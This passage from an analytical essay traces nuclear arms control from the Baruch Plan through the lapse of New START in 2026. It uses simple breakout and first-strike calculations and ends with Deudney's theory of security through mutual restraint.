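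Documents from Stalin's files, published in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that the Soviet position changed a little that autumn. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned in October that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, denounced the American plan as a device for keeping the monopoly. But in November he asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. The proposal would have left punishment for violations subject to the veto. In December the UN commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The US Department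 of Energy's *International Control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

Craig thinks that Stalin would never have accepted even the original Acheson-Lilienthal plan. It would have required him to open his country to inspectors and dismantle his atomic programme while the Americans still had bombs, and then trust an agency staffed largely from the West. Only the United States could supply the force to punish a violator, so Craig concludes that international control looked to Stalin like American rule. Craig adds that Baruch's terms amounted to a trap, because both governments knew the Soviet programme existed and would be open to punishment as soon as Stalin signed. That reading goes further than Baruch's speech, which listed breaches of the agreement as the acts to be punished. A government that declared its plants and handed them over might have escaped punishment, though it would have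 had neither a bomb nor a programme while the United States still had both.

Craig holds that Washington was no more willing. He argues that after news of Soviet atomic spying broke in February 1946, Truman and his advisers could not tolerate the risk of surrendering the bomb and then discovering a secret Soviet one, so they effectively dropped the idea of international control. But Craig wrongly dates the Acheson-Lilienthal report to January, before the spy scandal. The consultants finished it in mid-March, and three months later Baruch publicly proposed much the same Authority. The scandal therefore did not stop the proposal, though it may have hardened the American terms.

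In an earlier essay, *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), Craig writes that the Baruch Plan's drafters "quietly intended" it to fail. That claim fits poorly with the delegation's uncertainty about whether any bombs should remain, since people who were sure the plan would fail would have had little reason to worry about what followed its success. The same record also shows reluctance. Admiral Turner was uneasy that the public thought the United States had agreed to destroy its bombs, and he wanted the Joint Chiefs consulted before anyone made a definite commitment.

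Chace (1996) is more hopeful, suggesting in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson had succeeded. Nobody can test this directly, because no American delegate ever offered the Soviet government Acheson's version without Baruch's additions. But Stalin ordered a crash effort to build the bomb in August 1945, before either plan existed, which counts against Chace's view. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. This is a late recollection by a loyal official, but it agrees with what Stalin did. Baruch's additions made Soviet refusal easier to justify but probably did not cause it.

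### The problem of breakout

Both governments feared breakout, which means secretly or suddenly leaving an agreement in order to gain a decisive advantage. A simple calculation helps to show what an agreement needs in order to prevent it. Let p be the chance that others detect an attempt in time to stop it. Let L be what the cheating state loses if they do, and G what it gains if they don't, both compared with keeping the agreement. A state that weighs only these expected gains and losses will keep the agreement if

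pL > (1 − p)G, which is the same as G/L < p/(1 − p).

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody in 1946 could measure any of these quantities.

| Chance of timely detection (p) | Cheating does not pay if the gain is below |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 times the loss |
| 0.90 | 9 times the loss |
| 0.99 | 99 times the loss |
| 0.999 | 999 times the loss |

So if the chance of being caught is p = 0.99 and a state would lose 10 units if caught, it gains from cheating only when the prize is worth more than 990 units. That would be ample protection for most agreements, but it may not be enough when the prize is being the only state with atomic bombs.

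Much of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan can be read as an attempt to raise p and lower G. A secret programme has to go through several stages, and inspectors need to find only one of them. If they had a 70 per cent chance of noticing each of four stages, and the chances were independent, they would miss the whole programme less than 1 per cent of the time. The chances would not be independent, because a government that can hide a mine is probably good at hiding a refinery too. Spreading the plants among nations lowers G, since other nations could start building bombs as soon as they noticed that one had seized the plants on its territory. Baruch remarked that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb.

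The formula assumes that detection leads to a response, which shows why Baruch cared so much about punishment. Suppose inspectors would detect 99 per cent of attempts, but there is only an even chance that other governments would then act. A cheating state faces a 49.5 per cent chance of being stopped, and the tolerable gain falls from 99 times the loss to slightly less than the loss. Baruch was right that excellent inspection deters little if nobody acts on it. It is less clear that abolishing the veto would have helped much. Punishing the Soviet Union would have meant war whatever the voting rule, and the Joint Chiefs admitted that enforcement would most probably plunge the world into atomic warfare.

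If a government believes its rival may be cheating, it also values a secret bomb as insurance, which adds to G. Two governments that would both prefer a world without bombs can therefore both decide to cheat, and weak inspection makes each more likely to do so.

### Was 99 per cent good enough?

The Joint Chiefs wrote that no inspection system could be perfect in a world of fully sovereign states, and that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". Craig reports them as saying that a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not good enough. The Chiefs' statement was true, but a 99 per cent effective agreement could still be better than none, and they did not claim otherwise. In the same memorandum they wrote that the certain alternative to control was an atomic arms race, and that every effort to develop a system must therefore continue.

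A government that would refuse any agreement that might fail also has to count the danger of having no agreement. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the rival has an even chance of trying to cheat once in the next twenty years, and that inspectors would catch 99 per cent of such attempts. The chance of an undetected breakout is then 0.5 per cent. If an unrestrained arms race carries a 5 per cent chance of atomic war over the same period, the agreement is safer unless an undetected breakout would be more than ten times as bad as the war. Lilienthal's group made this kind of comparison in 1946, when it granted that any safeguards involve some risk and asked whether that risk was so large that it would be better to "abandon the world to national atomic armament".

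A cautious government might still refuse for several reasons. Ten separate attempts at 99 per cent detection would leave nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. The attempts that inspectors caught could also lead to war, which the comparison above leaves out. And in 1946 the United States' alternative to an agreement was several more years of monopoly followed by an arms race, not an arms race already at its most dangerous stage. An undetected Soviet bomb would have been worse for a disarmed America than for an armed one, so an American president could reasonably have demanded very good inspection, but not perfect inspection, because the monopoly was going to end anyway.

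### Morgenthau's change of mind

By the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs many times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and were building missiles to carry them between continents. Hans Morgenthau had spent the previous decade arguing against schemes for world government. Craig, who traces how Morgenthau changed his mind, notes that he called a world state a potential "totalitarian monster" in 1947 and later toyed with the idea of fighting limited nuclear wars.

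In 1957 Morgenthau told a Senate subcommittee that effective overall disarmament would be "tantamount to the establishment of a world government". Anyone who promised to abolish nuclear weapons would need the power to search every country and to overpower any that resisted. By about 1960 he had concluded that the nuclear danger pointed to merging all nations into one state, which "would have a monopoly of the most destructive instruments of violence". The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, another prominent realist, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. The Joint Chiefs had already described a world state as the final solution in 1946, though "as yet apparently unattainable".

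Morgenthau also thought a world state was unattainable, because it would have to be stronger than the United States or the Soviet Union, and neither would create a power that the other might come to control. He argued in the 1960 edition of his textbook that rivals compete in arms because they compete for power, so they have to settle the contest for power before they can disarm. He thought negotiation could ease particular quarrels, but he expected the contest itself to be decided by which system better met people's basic aspirations, which might take generations.

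The two quicker routes were for the United States to disarm alone, leaving the Soviet Union without a rival, and for the West to conquer the Soviet Union and impose a world state. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had at one point argued for war to bring about a world government. Morgenthau rejected both routes and recommended that the superpowers manage their rivalry more prudently, much as European states had done in the nineteenth century. He never worked out what the world state would look like, and in the 1960s he turned to opposing the Vietnam War.

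Craig and Deudney disagree about why Morgenthau stopped there. Deudney suggests that Morgenthau feared tyranny and could not imagine a world order built differently from a nation-state. Craig accepts the second point but thinks the first is out of date, because the remark about a monster comes from 1947. Craig writes that in 1960 Morgenthau treated the prevention of tyranny as a problem to solve in building a world state, and no longer as a reason not to build one. If Craig is right, Morgenthau stopped because of the rivalry between the superpowers.

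Morgenthau's argument holds only if the goal is complete disarmament, which had become much harder to verify by 1960. In 1946 only the United States had bombs, about nine of them, so inspectors would have been looking for new mines and factories. By 1960 the United States had roughly 18,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 1,600. An inspection system that accounted for 99 per cent of the Soviet warheads would have missed sixteen, enough to destroy sixteen American cities. A world state would have had to find those sixteen too. Its officials might have searched more freely and arrested anyone hiding them, but they could hardly have promised to find every warhead.

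A state would gain much less from hiding weapons if both sides openly kept some. Sixteen secret warheads would give it enormous power over a disarmed rival, but very little over one with several hundred warheads in submarines at sea. Agreements that limited weapons without abolishing them could therefore work with imperfect inspection, and the superpowers later negotiated such agreements. These left the nuclear danger in place, so they did not meet Morgenthau's demand for a way to remove it.

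In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war before Moscow agreed to withdraw them. Craig argues that after the crisis both sides settled for deterrence by the threat of mutual destruction, because it let them avoid nuclear war without submitting to an authority they did not control.

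## Nuclear deterrence and arms control, 1963 to 2026

Deterrence by nuclear retaliation needs no agreement. Each superpower only had to build weapons that could survive an attack and then destroy the attacker. By 1967 the United States had 41 submarines carrying sixteen nuclear missiles each, and the Soviet navy had no reliable way of finding them at sea. Even if a surprise attack had wrecked every American airfield and missile silo, these submarines could still have destroyed most large Soviet cities. The Soviet Union soon had submarines and protected silos of its own, so neither side could attack without risking its own destruction. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

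In 1968 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, wanted American forces to be able to absorb a surprise attack and still kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. He set the requirement no higher partly because further warheads would have added little to the damage.

Kenneth Waltz, an American realist, thought nuclear deterrence was enough to keep the peace. In a 1981 essay he argued that governments start conventional wars because they hope to win with acceptable losses, and they often misjudge their chances, as several did in 1914. With nuclear weapons, even a leader who calculates badly can see that a few surviving enemy warheads could destroy his largest cities. A state therefore needs only a modest force that can survive attack, and has no reason to match its rival missile for missile. Waltz even welcomed the slow spread of nuclear weapons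 to more countries. He claimed that major war between nuclear-armed states becomes very unlikely, which is slightly weaker than Craig's summary that a world of such states would never see war. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, but India kept its forces on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir.

### False alarms and the temptation to strike first

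Waltz's argument holds only if leaders know whether an attack is under way. Early on 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, although the president was not on board. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

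On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite signaled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Three weeks earlier the Soviet air force had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were very bad. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He distrusted the new system and doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently registered as rocket exhaust.

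Defenders of deterrence can say that in both cases people checked and nobody fired. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited even if he had reported an attack. But Deudney gives "dumb luck" much of the credit for surviving the Cold War, citing accidents with nuclear weapons and new evidence that the Cuban crisis came closer to nuclear use than people had thought.

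The absence of nuclear war since 1963 is only weak evidence that the annual risk is low. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had about a 53 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. With an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, that chance would have been about 94 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower estimate somewhat, but it is quite compatible with the higher one, which would make nuclear war more likely than not over the next century.

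A false alarm is most dangerous when leaders think they would gain by shooting first. Suppose they see a chance q that the other side is about to attack, and let F be the damage that its full attack would do. If they wait, they expect damage of qF. If they strike at once, they suffer R, the damage that the enemy's surviving weapons can still do in return. Leaders who care only about limiting damage to their own country will strike first if

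R < qF, which is the same as q > R/F.

If striking first would reduce the damage to a country only from 100 units to 90, its leaders would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming to justify striking. If it would reduce the damage to 10, they would need to be only just over 10 per cent sure. Their rivals can make the same calculation, and may attack because they fear that they are about to be attacked.

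Waltz assumed that R would stay close to F, but several inventions threatened to lower R. In the 1970s both superpowers began to put several accurate warheads on each missile, so one missile could destroy several others in their silos. Truthdig's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Racing* quotes analysts who calculated that later improvements had roughly tripled the killing power of American ballistic missiles, which is what one would expect if a country were planning to disarm its enemies in a surprise attack. The improvements do not prove that the United States had such a plan, and Russian submarines and mobile missiles would still be hard to destroy. But Russian generals cannot be sure what an American president intends, so they have to plan for what American weapons can do.

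Many supporters of deterrence, whom Deudney calls reformers, think that deterrence alone is too vulnerable to accident, haste and irrational decisions. They accept a world of separate armed states, but want rivals to agree to arrange their weapons in less threatening ways. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

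### Limiting defence: the ABM Treaty

Missile defence also lowers R. The defences that either side could build in the 1960s would not have stopped thousands of warheads, but they might have stopped the few dozen that survived a surprise attack. Having such a defence could therefore make striking first more attractive. When Americans put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, he objected that defence was moral and attack was not. Soviet leaders had accepted the case for limits by May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

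The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. The treaty forbade them to defend their whole territory or to base defensive systems at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. The Soviet Union used its site to protect Moscow, while the United States protected a missile field in North Dakota and shut the site down within months of finishing it.

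The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by satellite, without inspectors, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide forbidden work from them. A joint commission discussed complaints. This was enough because a national missile defence needs huge radars that take years to build. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking spacecraft, but they admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. No higher authority had forced them to, although by then Mikhail Gorbachev badly wanted better relations with the West.

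The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty permitted either party to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Congress did not vote on the withdrawal. Russia called the decision a mistake and, the day after the treaty ended, renounced START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Vladimir Putin later cited the American withdrawal to justify new weapons that could evade missile defences.

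### Inspectors at the factory gate: the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any capital in Western Europe. NATO responded in 1983 by deploying American cruise missiles and the Pershing II, a ballistic missile that could reach Soviet territory from West Germany in about ten minutes. An officer in Petrov's position would then have had even less time to decide whether an alarm was real.

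Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a far larger agreement at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, they discussed eliminating nuclear weapons altogether, but the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for missile defence. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

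Satellites alone could not check this ban, because a mobile missile fits inside a shed. The two governments exchanged lists of missiles and bases and let each other's inspectors count the missiles, watch them being destroyed and return at short notice. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in the Urals and checked what left through the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. These inspections were much narrower than the international control that Stalin's government had opposed in 1946, since they covered one class of missile and left every factory under national control. A complete ban made inspection easier, because a single banned missile anywhere proved a violation.

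Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it and claimed that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. The treaty's joint commission did not resolve the dispute, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the banned missiles. If inspections had continued, they might not have caught the Russian tests, but the two sides would have had more evidence to discuss than intelligence that the United States was reluctant to publish.

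### Counting warheads: New START

The treaties on intercontinental weapons set ceilings, which are harder to check than a ban because inspectors must tell permitted weapons from extra ones. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many, so the real totals could be somewhat higher.

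Each country could make up to eighteen inspections a year. At a Russian base, for example, American inspectors chose a missile and had its crew open the nose. The crew put covers over the warheads so that the inspectors could count the covered objects without learning how the weapons worked. Because the Russians didn't know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, hiding extra warheads on any of them risked discovery. The parties also gave every missile and bomber an identifying number, exchanged full data twice a year, and notified each other when they moved or scrapped a weapon.

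According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that he could not let Americans into nuclear bases while Washington and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped the data exchanges, but both governments said they still observed the treaty's ceilings, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). For its last three years, the treaty therefore rested mostly on the two governments' promises, which each side checked with its own satellites and spies. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile.

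The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the main limits for one more year if the United States did the same. In January 2026 President Trump said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires", according to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. It expired on 5 February 2026. Washington and Moscow then had no agreed ceiling on their long-range weapons for the first time since 1972, apart from some gaps between treaties when both sides continued to respect the limits.

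### What has followed New START

Nothing had replaced the treaty by late November 2026. American and Russian negotiators discussed the matter in Abu Dhabi as the treaty expired, and the Kremlin said both sides saw the need for quick talks. They agreed to restore regular contact between senior military officers, which had lapsed in 2021. But in late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

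On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and that Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that the next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or with China as well. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis of the summit, adds that Putin offered to keep respecting the old ceilings while negotiators worked on new ones, but Trump declined.

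The American government's main reason is China. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), a group at an American weapons laboratory, summarizes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's argument that limits on the United States and Russia alone can no longer keep the balance stable. China's stockpile has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. American planners now worry about having to deter two large nuclear powers at once, and a treaty with one does not restrict the other. This is a reasonable argument for including China in a later treaty, but a weaker one for refusing a one-year limit in the meantime, since China's stockpile is still about a sixth of the American one.

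China has its own reasons to stay out. Portal Obronny explains that because China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, its small force has to survive an attack, and it relies on concealment to do so. Inspections and data exchanges would help an enemy find the weapons. In the earlier calculation, this could reduce the damage a country would expect to suffer if it struck China first. The Soviet Union and the United States could safely show each other their missiles because each had so many, including some in submarines that no inspector could locate.

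*From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the United States and Russia still observe several Cold War restraints, including advance notice of missile launches. Their nuclear risk reduction centres exchange messages day and night. On 11 September 2001 the American centre used this channel to assure Moscow that the alert of US forces was not directed at Russia. The analysis also reports the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis's view that China would probably stay below 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has, so all three countries might voluntarily accept that limit, although they would have no agreed way to verify it.

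Zubenko (2026), in *A New Strategic Reality*, observes that the loss of the ceilings may not change the balance immediately but lets both governments plan for larger forces. They can add warheads to existing missiles much faster than they can build new submarines. Without inspections, each side may also assume that the other has already begun adding warheads.

### How far was this negarchy?

A negarchy needs agreed limits and a way to block violations. The treaties met the first requirement quite well. Rivals who thought they might have to destroy each other agreed on how many interceptors, missiles and warheads each could have, and later opened their bases to each other's officers. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years and the INF Treaty thirty-one with no sovereign over the parties, although Hobbes would have expected such covenants to fail.

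The treaties did less well at blocking violations. When Russia stopped the New START inspections, the United States could only withhold its own data in return. The injured party's last resort was to leave the treaty and rearm, but each side would have been free to arm without any treaty. The treaties also had no equivalent of the marshals who could arrest smugglers in the American Union before 1861, so nobody could arrest a Russian general for building a prohibited cruise missile.

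Whether mutual restraint lasts depends less on the right to leave than on whether a member would lose something important by leaving. Deudney's own design for a nuclear union includes explicit options for withdrawal, so he does not think that a negarchy has to hold its members forever. In 2001 American officials judged that Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences on the United States for abandoning the ABM Treaty, and the restraint ended once the United States no longer needed it.

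The treaties also left every warhead under national command. As Deudney notes, they mostly limited missiles and bombers rather than the warheads themselves. An American president could still order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Deudney calls such arrangements despotic and would put more than one authority in charge of the decision. Arms control created some mutual restraint between the two governments but left control of nuclear weapons strictly hierarchical within each.

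Deudney regards nuclear arms control as an unfinished project. In a passage that Craig quotes, he writes that, if completed, it "produces an exit from interstate anarchy" without a world state, because every state would come to depend on the arrangement for its security. He places "shallow" arms control, such as ceilings on missiles, and "deep" arms control, such as dismantling all deployed warheads, on one continuum. Both lengthen the time between deciding to use nuclear weapons and being able to use them. He blames the recent collapse on governments that stopped maintaining the agreements, and denies that arms control itself has failed.

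Craig thinks that arms control only managed the rivalry. He writes that institutions constrain nuclear states no more than they did sixty years ago, and that these states hold back because they fear retaliation. He is right that no institution could have stopped a launch. But fear of retaliation alone would not have made the two governments destroy 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, or leave most of their territory for decades without missile defences that they could have begun to build.

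A harder objection for Deudney is that the agreements may have followed good relations instead of producing them. According to *Nuclear Disarmament*, Hedley Bull agreed with Morgenthau that political tension causes armaments, not the reverse. The strategist Colin Gray called arms control "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible". The deepest cuts came as the Cold War was ending, and some were made without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons. The war in Ukraine later ended cooperation on New START when that cooperation would have been most useful.

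The ABM Treaty does not fit Gray's rule. Nixon mined Haiphong harbour, in Soviet-backed North Vietnam, less than three weeks before he signed the treaty in Moscow. Washington and Moscow were still serious rivals, and they agreed because both wanted to avoid an expensive arms race that could have made a first strike more tempting. Gallagher (2019), in *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, criticises arms controllers for treating their work as a technical way to stabilise deterrence and neglecting political relations. The record partly supports her, since governments gave up well-designed inspections once they decided that the other side was an enemy to defeat.

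Completing Deudney's project would also be harder than starting it, because deep disarmament brings back the problem of breakout, which the planners of 1946 could not solve. Deudney proposes dismantling the deployed weapons but keeping the means to rebuild them, in hardened and defended sites that the members monitor together, so that a cheater would soon face other nuclear powers again. No nuclear-armed state has tried this, and since February 2026 the two largest have had no agreed limit from which to negotiate reductions.

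## Deudney's theory of security through mutual restraint, 1993 to 2007

Deudney's hopes for arms control depend on a more general argument, which he developed in articles during the 1990s and set out in full in *Bounding Power* (2007). Part of it explains why separate states can no longer protect their people, and the rest explains why a world state would not protect them either. Its main steps are:

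1. People are secure only where something restrains violent power.
2. In an anarchy where violence interdependence is intense, the restraints are too weak to keep anyone secure.
3. Technology has enlarged the space in which violence interdependence is intense, and since the development of nuclear missiles this space has been the whole Earth.
4. People everywhere therefore need some common government over the means of violence.
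5. A government that nothing effectively checks can be as dangerous to its subjects as a first anarchy.
6. States have needed concentrated war powers mainly to deal with enemies outside their borders.
7. A world government would have no outside enemy, so its members could deny it those powers.
8. People can therefore be secure only under a common government that consists of mutual restraints, and such a government is possible.

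Deudney calls his starting point "normative survivalism" because it puts freedom from violence ahead of other political goods. Someone could accept all the facts in the argument and still reject the conclusion if they would rather risk nuclear war than share control of weapons with foreigners.

The dangers of anarchy and of unchecked government do not show that a third arrangement is possible, since people might have no alternative to the two. Deudney uses the claims about outside enemies to show that an alternative exists, so his argument depends on them most.

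The publisher's summary of Deudney's *Bounding Power* uses "government" in a broad sense when it describes a "mutually restraining world government". Vargas (2007) explains in a review of the book that Deudney wants joint control of nuclear weapons by bodies without a monopoly of force. States would continue to exist, partly because Deudney thinks that they are very unlikely to give up their sovereignty and that nobody could conquer them all.

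### How the dangerous space grew

Realists such as Waltz compare international systems mainly by the distribution of power, for instance whether there are two great powers or five. In his 1993 article *Dividing Realism*, Deudney separated this from how destructive the available weapons are. Two equal kingdoms armed with muskets have the same distribution of power as two equal states armed with hydrogen bombs, but only the states with hydrogen bombs can destroy each other within hours.

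As weapons improve, Vargas explains, a political unit that was large enough to protect its people in the age of the bow becomes too small in the age of gunpowder. In 1494 a French army brought mobile cannon to Italy that could break old town walls in days, and within a few decades France and Spain had ended the independence of several Italian states. Applied to four settings, Deudney's degrees of violence interdependence give roughly these results:

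| Setting | How soon a serious attack can arrive | What it can destroy | Violence interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants of a city without police | Minutes | Any person or household | Intense |
| European states about 1700 | Weeks or months | A town or border province in one season | Strong between neighbours, weak at a distance |
| European states, 1870 to 1945 | Days by rail, later hours by air | An army in weeks, a city in a few nights | Strong, becoming intense |
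| Nuclear powers since about 1960 | About half an hour | A country's main cities | Intense |

Before 1492, violence interdependence between Europe and America was absent, since neither could reach the other.

The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 seems to contradict the entry for early modern Europe, because by common estimates it killed at least a fifth of the people in the German lands. Part of the explanation is that the killing took a generation, which left rulers time to raise new troops, change sides or pay an army to go away. The size of states explains more, since a large kingdom like France could lose a province and recover, but a small principality could lose everything in one campaign. The degree of violence interdependence therefore depends on which states are compared, and in 1700 it was already close to intense for the smallest.

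Industrial Europe is the hardest case to classify. In 1870 Prussia and its allies used railways to bring more than 400,000 soldiers to the French border in under three weeks. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks, and in July 1943 British bombers started fires in Hamburg that killed more than 30,000 people. If Europe had become a first anarchy by 1914, Deudney can treat the world wars as the expected result. But anyone who uses the wars to date the change cannot also use them as evidence for the theory. Some observers did see the danger in advance. H. G. Wells, whom Deudney treats as an important forerunner, published a novel in 1908 in which airships bomb New York and the war brings down civilisation.

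The nuclear entry is easier to defend, although Deudney exaggerates when he writes that transport became ten thousand times faster between the railway and the ballistic missile. An intercontinental missile travels at about 24,000 kilometres an hour, about 250 times as fast as a train travelling at 100. But at that speed it can still reach any large city before a government has time to meet and deliberate properly.

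Since the 1980s, Deudney has also been able to cite nuclear winter. Soot from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. If the effect is large, even remote New Zealand would be exposed, and an attacker would starve its own people whether or not anyone fired back.

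### Why gathering more force stops working

In *Nuclear Weapons and the Waning of the Real-State*, Deudney (1995) turned to how nuclear weapons affect the state. He uses "real-state" to mean a state that protects its people by gathering as much military force as it can, keeping it ready and using it. In the Theory Talks interview, he explains that realists recommend this approach everywhere, although it works only where the means of violence are scarce and slow. A king could hold his frontier better with more cannon, but a state cannot stop an enemy's missiles by building more of its own.

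Deudney's alternative is to demobilise and slow down the means of violence. For example, if two governments stored their warheads miles from their missiles, neither could launch an attack within hours of deciding to. Officials would have days to investigate a warning like the one Petrov received in 1983. Deudney calls this the republican-federal way of providing protection, because the American Union had also relied on keeping most of its force unmobilised.

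A supporter of deterrence would reply that missiles protect people by threatening retaliation, even though they cannot stop an attack. Deudney must therefore also claim that deterrence is likely to fail at some point. His argument about speed only partly supports this claim, because slow weapons reduce the danger of war by mistake but do less to stop a government that has thought carefully and still wants to attack.

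### Killing by governments

Deudney's case against hierarchy depends on unchecked rulers having killed many people. The best-known figures come from the political scientist Rudolph Rummel. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the number who died in battle. He counted massacres, executions, and deaths in labour camps and in famines that he thought governments had caused deliberately. He attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union, 35 million to Communist China and 21 million to Nazi Germany. He later raised his total for the whole century to 262 million, mainly by adding deaths under colonial rule and in the Chinese famine that began in 1958.

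Many historians think these totals are much too high. Rummel put deaths in Soviet labour camps at nearly 40 million, whereas the camp records that became available around 1990 show fewer than two million. The records leave out some victims, including prisoners released shortly before they died, but these omissions could hardly explain so large a gap. Rummel mostly collected other people's estimates and chose a figure between the highest and the lowest, which works badly if the estimates come from poor sources. Tomislav Dulić, who checked the figures for Yugoslavia in 2004, concluded that this method had inflated them. The Chinese famine killed perhaps 30 million people, but scholars disagree about whether Mao Zedong knowingly let them starve or his officials hid the disaster from him for too long.

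The comparison with battle deaths is also misleading because it leaves out civilians who died in wars from bombing, hunger and disease. Many deaths also resulted from both war between states and unchecked rule. Most of the people the Nazis murdered lived in countries Germany had invaded, so they were victims of a war between states as well as of an unchecked ruler.

Deudney's argument requires only that unchecked governments have killed on something like the scale of wars, not that Rummel's ratio is correct. That claim still holds after the corrections. Even if the true Soviet figure were 10 million, Rummel's original total would still be about 117 million. The three governments Rummel found deadliest also had very little to restrain them at home.

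A world state could be worse than any of these governments because nobody outside it could intervene. The Khmer Rouge killed or starved well over a million Cambodians in less than four years, and the killing ended in January 1979 because the Vietnamese army drove them from power. In Craig's summary of Deudney's view, such "death by state" could become inescapable under a tyrannical world state.

One can object that fear of foreign enemies helped cause some of the killing. Stalin's police justified many of the arrests of 1937 and 1938 as removing spies and traitors before a coming war. A world state would have no foreign spies to fear, so it might kill fewer people than Rummel's record suggests. Deudney could hardly dispute that foreign enemies matter, since his own proposal depends on it.

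### A government without an outside enemy

States that fear attack need someone who can decide quickly and in secret, and soldiers who are ready to obey, but these powers can also be used against their own citizens. Republican writers noticed that the danger to liberty depends on the kind of force needed against outside enemies. Venice, the Netherlands and England could defend themselves largely at sea, as Vargas recounts, and a fleet is of little use for controlling citizens inland. A republic with a long land frontier usually needed an army and, like Rome, risked having that army used against its citizens.

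Deudney extends this to the whole world. Unless there is an invasion from space, a world government would never have to defend itself against foreigners, so it would not need an army, a fleet, or a chief executive who can start a war. Its members could leave these out from the beginning, rather than build a powerful state first and then look for ways to control it.

The supporters of world government in the 1940s had taken the more dangerous course. Deudney recounts that some wanted a complete federal state, and others a world body that held only a monopoly of nuclear weapons. All of them saw that a world government might become despotic and proposed many checks and balances, but none seemed strong enough to rely on. Deudney thinks they could not solve this problem because they wanted to give one body all the weapons. He compares nuclear-armed states to eggs that realists have mistaken for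 billiard balls, and says they need a carton rather than a bigger ball. He would forbid every actor, including the union, to have nuclear weapons ready for use.

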